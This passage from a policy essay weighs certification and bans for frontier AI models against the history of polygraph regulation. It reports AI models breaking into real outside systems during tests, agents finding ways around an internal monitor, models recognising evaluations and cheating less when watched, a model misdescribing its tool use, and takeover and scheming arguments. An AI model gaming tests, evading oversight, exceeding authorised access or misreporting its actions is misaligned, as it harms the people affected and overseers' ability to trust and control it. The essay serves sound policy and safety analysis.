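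The bill's threshold could also become outdated. Its duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Hashim finds Anthropic's draft even less adaptable, because it never lets the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But he credits the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

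Either bill would also displace much of the state law described above. Mollenkamp reports that the June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The bill as introduced would override a narrower set of state laws, those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but with no end date. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

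An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, puts more of the burden on developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would forbid the release of an advanced model unless its developer took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in testing.

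None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Calls for a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter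 65* described it.

The statement reverses the burden of proof in the two American bills. Suppose 30 percent of experts believe that a new system would escape human control, and the rest do not. The statement's moratorium would continue, because there would be no consensus that the system is safe. The FRONTIER Act would allow the system unless the Secretary judged that a catastrophe was present or impending and could point to adequate evidence. Anthropic's draft would allow it unless a judge was also persuaded, which seems unlikely when most experts disagree.

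Requiring public support as well as scientific consensus makes sense if accidents are not the only objection to superintelligence. Even a controllable superintelligence could put most people out of work or give its owners great power, and technical experts have no special authority to accept those outcomes for everyone else.

To work as law, the statement would need much more detail, including who decides when a consensus exists and how to recognize superintelligence before someone has built it. It also bans development as well as release, which could make the scientific condition hard to meet. Supporters can answer that researchers can study control in weaker systems and in theory, but skeptics doubt that such results would carry over to a much more capable system. The economists who study AI regulation were divided over the same question of whether evidence arrives while society waits or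 only through use.

Some proposals restrict things that inspectors can count. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. Draft treaties have proposed capping the computing power used in training, since large computing centers are hard to hide. A cap is much easier to enforce than a ban on models that reach a certain level of ability. But it would stop harmless large models along with dangerous ones, and it could miss a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

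A halt in one country would also give developers a reason to move, much as employers sent Maryland applicants to Virginia for polygraph tests. Campaigners therefore want an international agreement, but no such treaty is in force. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new public movement that demands an agreement to slow AI down.

### Internal use and testing

Developers have sometimes held models back when no law required it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. It published smaller versions first and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to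 be able to repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

In both cases the developer chose the trigger, judged the evidence and decided when the restriction would end. These examples show that companies will sometimes give up sales for safety, but a competitor could have chosen differently. They also show that a model can be in use long before the public gets it. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to selected customers counts as deployment and requires a public report. Deployment doesn't include use by the developer's own staff or access given to outsiders mainly to evaluate or develop the model.

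Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. OpenAI, Meta and Google also reported that their models had entered real systems during tests.

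Requiring a license to release a model would not have prevented these break-ins, since they happened during testing. Certification could make such accidents more common, because a developer has to test a model's dangerous abilities to certify that it is safe. A law that requires such tests therefore also needs rules on how to contain them.

The existing reporting rules have gaps here too. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only damaged a company's computers might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act has no such injury requirement. It also requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and its emergency orders can restrict development and internal use as well as release. But a break-in like those of 2026 would justify an order only if it pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

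In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the 2026 incidents beyond the Commission's reach. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-ins affected real companies. A developer can answer that "testing in real-world conditions" means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that its testers had intended a simulation.

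The timing of each test could matter more than that phrase. The exemption is much harder to invoke if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the test was then not research before its release. The developer's argument is stronger if nobody outside the company had used the model. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Those investigations may lead to the first official answer.

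Outside assessors can cover some of what the law misses. An October 2026 METR report describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A check limited to the finished product could easily have missed that gap. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

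### Government and military use

The FRONTIER Act excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore treat a company's use of a model to attack foreign power stations as grounds for an emergency order, but not the same attack lawfully carried out by an American agency. The EU's exemption for purely military and security systems is narrower in one respect, because a model that its developer also sells to civilian customers remains covered for those customers.

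Governments can defend these exemptions by arguing that military agencies have their own chains of command and can't publish their plans. That is a fair reason for secret reports and separate inspectors, but a weak reason for having no outside check, because a model that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever was using it. Like the exemptions from the polygraph ban, these exemptions apply where a mistake could do the most damage.

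## Whether safety tests can support certification of frontier models

The dispute over polygraph screening was about whether the polygraph worked at all. Nobody seriously doubts that frontier models can write software or draft a contract, but people dispute whether tests before release can show that the models are safe.

Congress could ban polygraph screening and leave employers to hire without it, because the test itself was doing the harm. A safety test for frontier models is meant to prevent harm, so banning it would protect nobody. If the safety tests turn out to be invalid, a government still has to decide whether to allow models that no one can certify.

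### From a threat to a decision

A pre-release evaluation usually has five steps. For cyberattacks, they look like this:

1. The developer describes a threat, such as a model that can break into well-protected computer systems with little human help.
2. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the threat, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a copy of a web browser.
3. They score the model, for example by the share of tasks it completes at least once in 30 attempts.
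4. They compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, limit access to it or add protections.

The threshold describes what a model could do in the world, but the score comes from the stand-in tasks, so someone has to judge how well the score indicates real-world capability. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert opinion that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. The following month it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to meet the Critical threshold, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A certificate for such a model would have to cover the protections too, because the tests have already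 shown that the model could do serious harm without them.

Judgments about biological and chemical weapons are often less clear. Anthropic uses one threshold for help with known weapons and another for help with new ones. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the first but not the second, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

For example, Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a trial where people planned a virology procedure. Those who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 11.6 for those who had only the internet. The model clearly helped, but the trial can't determine how much help is too much.

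Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview evaluation. This is a reasonable response to unclear results, but it leaves an outside certifier without a fixed standard for deciding whether a model passes.

### What benchmarks measure

Many safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

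The review covered published research benchmarks on many subjects, so a developer's private tests for dangerous abilities could be better or worse. A benchmark may also be valid even if there is no evidence that it is. The review shows that researchers often skip checking whether a benchmark is valid, as employers did with polygraph screening.

Disputed definitions are another problem. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example from alignment research. Testers can usually agree on whether a model broke into a computer, but may disagree about whether its answer to a question about drugs was harmless. Tests of concrete abilities are therefore probably easier to certify than tests of good character.

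### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, as a job applicant does in an interview than at work. It can do so deliberately only if it recognizes the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them to identify the tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is guesswork. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

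Some tests are much easier to recognize than others. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts from traditional tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4 percent of the real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable because of obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

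Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is harder to establish, and the results are mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models acted in tests and in similar real situations when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests.

Telling a model what the test was measuring had a large effect on the results, but telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test moved the results in opposite directions. A model might, for example, ignore a warning because it mistakes the exercise for a test of persistence, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

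In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), testers tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when they added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced cheating from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a safety test that Fable 5.2 recognizes as a test could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

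Anthropic's audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 raises the same concern. Based on a review of the model's internal activity, awareness of the test was judged to have shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

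A certifier would reject some good models if tests made them look worse than they are, and approve some bad ones if tests made them look better. It could correct for the error if every model's results were skewed in the same direction by a similar amount, but the evidence so far suggests that the direction depends on the model and on what the model infers the test is about.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how far its behavior matches what its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognize the test. The paper also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The evaluator's refusal was still sensible, because a small average effect across models gives little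 reassurance about one particular model.

### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct way to check a safety test is to compare its results with what the model does after release. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this with a method called deployment simulation. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, used these rates as forecasts, and later compared them with the rates in real use.

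Some of these categories concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as sexual material. For those that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. OpenAI had been publishing these older tests in its safety reports. The simulation was right 84 percent of the time when the comparison also included misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user, which the older method doesn't cover.

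The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a web search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

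Deployment simulation also covers only the ways people already use an older model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

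This history can support either side of the debate over certification. The tests missed the problem, but the company noticed it while few people were using the model. This suggests that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers also need to monitor models and be able to withdraw them. A one-time certificate is therefore hard to defend, though a provisional one could be justified.

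### What a clean record proves

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5 percent, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. Passing every test therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, provided the tests are independent of each other and representative of real use.

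| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 570,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still get a perfect score on a test of that size 59 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for a model with a failure rate of one in 100. Tests of ordinary size will therefore usually detect common failures but often miss rare ones.

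How low a failure rate must be depends on the harm the failure could cause. A chatbot that gives one user in a million a rude answer is not a public danger, but if the failure is a usable plan for a biological weapon, the same rate would mean 100 cases in 100 million uses, which could be intolerable. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

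Trials in real tests are also seldom independent. Testers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000.

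How well the tests represent real use matters even more. Suppose 1 percent of real conversations are of a kind the tests leave out, and the model fails in 5 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, however many tests it passes. The omitted conversations can differ from the tested ones only in grammar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

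An unrepresentative test can also be too hard. If testers use only the requests most likely to cause trouble and the model passes them all, it will probably do at least as well in ordinary conversations. But the result may not hold for people who attack the model on purpose, because they don't behave like ordinary users.

Attackers who fail to get past a model's safeguards can try again. If each attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once. After 10,000 attempts, the chance is 95 percent. Real attackers would do better, because they can learn from each refusal what to change. Once someone publishes a method that works, the safeguards may fail close to 100 percent of the time against people who copy it.

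Developers often don't publish enough to calculate these limits. Kaur looked at nine of their public safety documents and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0 percent could be a rounded 0.4 percent, which is four failures in every 1,000 trials.

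Skilled attackers working for the tester can provide better evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence, when the test is meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

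The percentages in that example are invented. To measure the first one, testers would have to test the team on models already known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a result. The measurement would also overstate the team's performance if the model under test hides its abilities better than the known ones do. Still, a certifier could practically require this measurement.

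### Where the polygraph comparison holds

An Illinois license showed that a polygraph examiner knew the trade, but not that polygraph screening worked. An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own safety plan has the same limitation, because the developer can run every test in the plan and still miss the danger. Under the White House accord, for example, companies write their own standards.

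Both licensing and certification can also give false reassurance. Employers took state licensing as approval of the polygraph itself, and a company may likewise trust a certified model to handle payments or change software without supervision. If the certificate rests on tests that the model could recognize as tests, it doesn't justify the company's decision to reduce its own checks.

Polygraph screening and AI safety tests are both weaker when the problem they look for is rare. Spies are so rare that nearly everyone who fails a polygraph screening for spies is innocent. A model can pass many tests and still fail catastrophically later, because such failures are rare too. Both tests are therefore least informative about the harms officials most want to prevent. Lawmakers have added to the problem by exempting some government and military uses, where a mistake could be especially serious.

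Polygraph examiners had a business reason to defend the technique, and developers who test their own models have a similar reason to present them as safe. But Anthropic has published unfavorable conclusions. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". This suggests that the company responds to bad news and that its earlier assessment was too confident.

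### Where the comparison fails

Frontier models offer much larger benefits than polygraph screening did. The long-running OpenAI model whose misbehavior the company's tests missed had also disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Banning such models would remove a danger, but society would also lose real discoveries. Employers that gave up polygraph screening lost a signal of doubtful value. The larger benefits are a reason not to ban frontier models, but they don't make the safety tests more accurate.

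The range of uses also makes frontier models harder to ban or certify. A polygraph examiner asks about theft or leaks, and researchers can at least try to measure whether the answers are right. A frontier model may write poetry for one user and run a company's computers for another. A ban on the model stops both uses, while a certificate has to cover both, as well as uses nobody has thought of yet. Good results in one use are weak evidence about the other.

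Safety tests are also improving much faster than the polygraph did, which hardly changed between the 1920s and 1988. OpenAI's researchers checked their forecasts against real use within a few months. In November 2026, the nonprofit research group Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

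The possibility of better tests is a good reason not to base a permanent ban only on the weakness of today's tests. It gives less reason to trust the next certificate, because better tests help only if they improve faster than models' ability to recognize them. In Li and colleagues' study, each new generation of models recognized tests better than the last.

A final difference is that users can download substitutes from abroad. After 1988, employers could switch to written tests, but those were subject to American law. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a model, and no government can recall the copies. If the United States banned its own frontier models, some users would turn to these, which might not be easier to test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never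 recognizing tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

Substitutes weaken a ban most when they are as capable as the models it removes. If foreign models are behind, a domestic ban would still delay the newest dangerous abilities and give defenders some time. Substitutes also weaken strict certification, because it makes domestic models slower or more expensive to release. They are therefore mainly a reason for international rules, or for rules on what companies may do with any model, foreign or domestic.

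### Three answers to weak evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems but do not choose the goals that result. They think a system much more capable than people would probably have goals that conflict with human survival and be able to pursue them.

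Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can experiment only on AI systems too weak to take over, but need to know how a system will behave once it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch. If the first superintelligent system fails, they argue, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. They think more tests of weaker systems would not solve this problem, so they call for an international treaty backed by monitoring of advanced computer chips.

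Evidence that some models behave differently in tests supports one step of this argument, but it does not establish the others, such as the claim that a more capable system would want to take over. Critics can also reply that abilities grow gradually, so developers will see smaller failures first and correct them, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that corrections that work on a weak system may fail on a strong one.

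Supporters of licensing and safety cases think developers can provide enough evidence to justify a release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues for licensing because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models can spread beyond anyone's control, so a regulator needs to act before that happens.

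Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests for two abilities a model would need to succeed at "scheming", or secretly pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The model would have to understand its situation and get around the people and software watching it. The researchers argue that a model that does badly on these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in real use, whatever its goals are.

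This kind of argument doesn't require millions of trials, because it concerns what a model can do at its best, not how often it misbehaves. But it assumes that the model isn't hiding its abilities, and it no longer works once a new model succeeds at the tested tasks. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to show when people keep trying to break them. Supporters of safety cases can accept this and say a developer who can't make the argument shouldn't release the model. That would be a ban on uncertified models, and its effect would depend largely on how often the regulator refused certification.

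Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the model is the right thing to certify. They have argued that safety depends mostly on context. For example, when a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the sender will use it for marketing or to steal passwords, and the harm depends on that use. Email filters and secure logins can stop the theft whichever model wrote the email.

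*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades because organizations adopt new tools slowly, which leaves time to respond. It favors resilience, meaning stronger defenses that limit harm from any source and help people recover. It also warns that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure and leave everyone else less prepared.

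Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits everyday misuse well. It is less convincing for a new biological weapon, since society can't update its defenses against disease as quickly as it can update an email filter. It also applies less well to a model that causes harm on its own during testing, before anyone has put it to use. They consider such catastrophic scenarios speculative and think resilience would help even if they are right about only part of the risk.

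These disagreements depend on whether the first serious failure will be small enough to recover from. If it will be, learning through limited release makes sense. But a record of successful corrections offers little reassurance if that failure could be final, and no test carried out so far can show which is the case.

### Banning uses and certifying models

A legislature can ban some uses of a general-purpose model while certifying the model itself. The EU already forbids employers from using any AI model to infer workers' emotions, and it regulates the largest models separately. *Against Predictive Optimization*, which Narayanan and Kapoor helped write, fits this approach because it argued for a presumption against one class of uses.

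A ban suits a use that would be wrong even if it were accurate, or whose accuracy nobody can measure. Certification would address dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as cyberattacks. Banning criminal uses adds little protection against these dangers, because the people responsible are already breaking the law. Bans on particular uses would still be hard to enforce against people who use a general model in private.

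The certificate should also cover a narrower claim than that the model is "safe". A developer might claim that its coding agent deletes files without permission in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions. About 3,000 independent, representative sessions with no such deletions would support this, and a developer could afford to run that many. The certificate could name the version tested and the kind of work covered, and expire when either changes. Regulators could also require the developer to publish a forecast and check it after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) already combines fixed tests, monitoring of training and real use, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and explains where each falls short.

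To guard against catastrophic misuse, a developer can sometimes restrict one function instead of the whole model. When Anthropic's software detects that someone is using Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity work, it switches them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator could forbid public access to the dangerous function and certify the rest. Testers would then need to check that the software catches dangerous requests even when people disguise them, which requires skilled attackers as well as a list of prompts.

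Software that detects dangerous requests works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who has the weights can remove that software. Before allowing a developer to publish weights, a certifier would therefore need evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, even after retraining.
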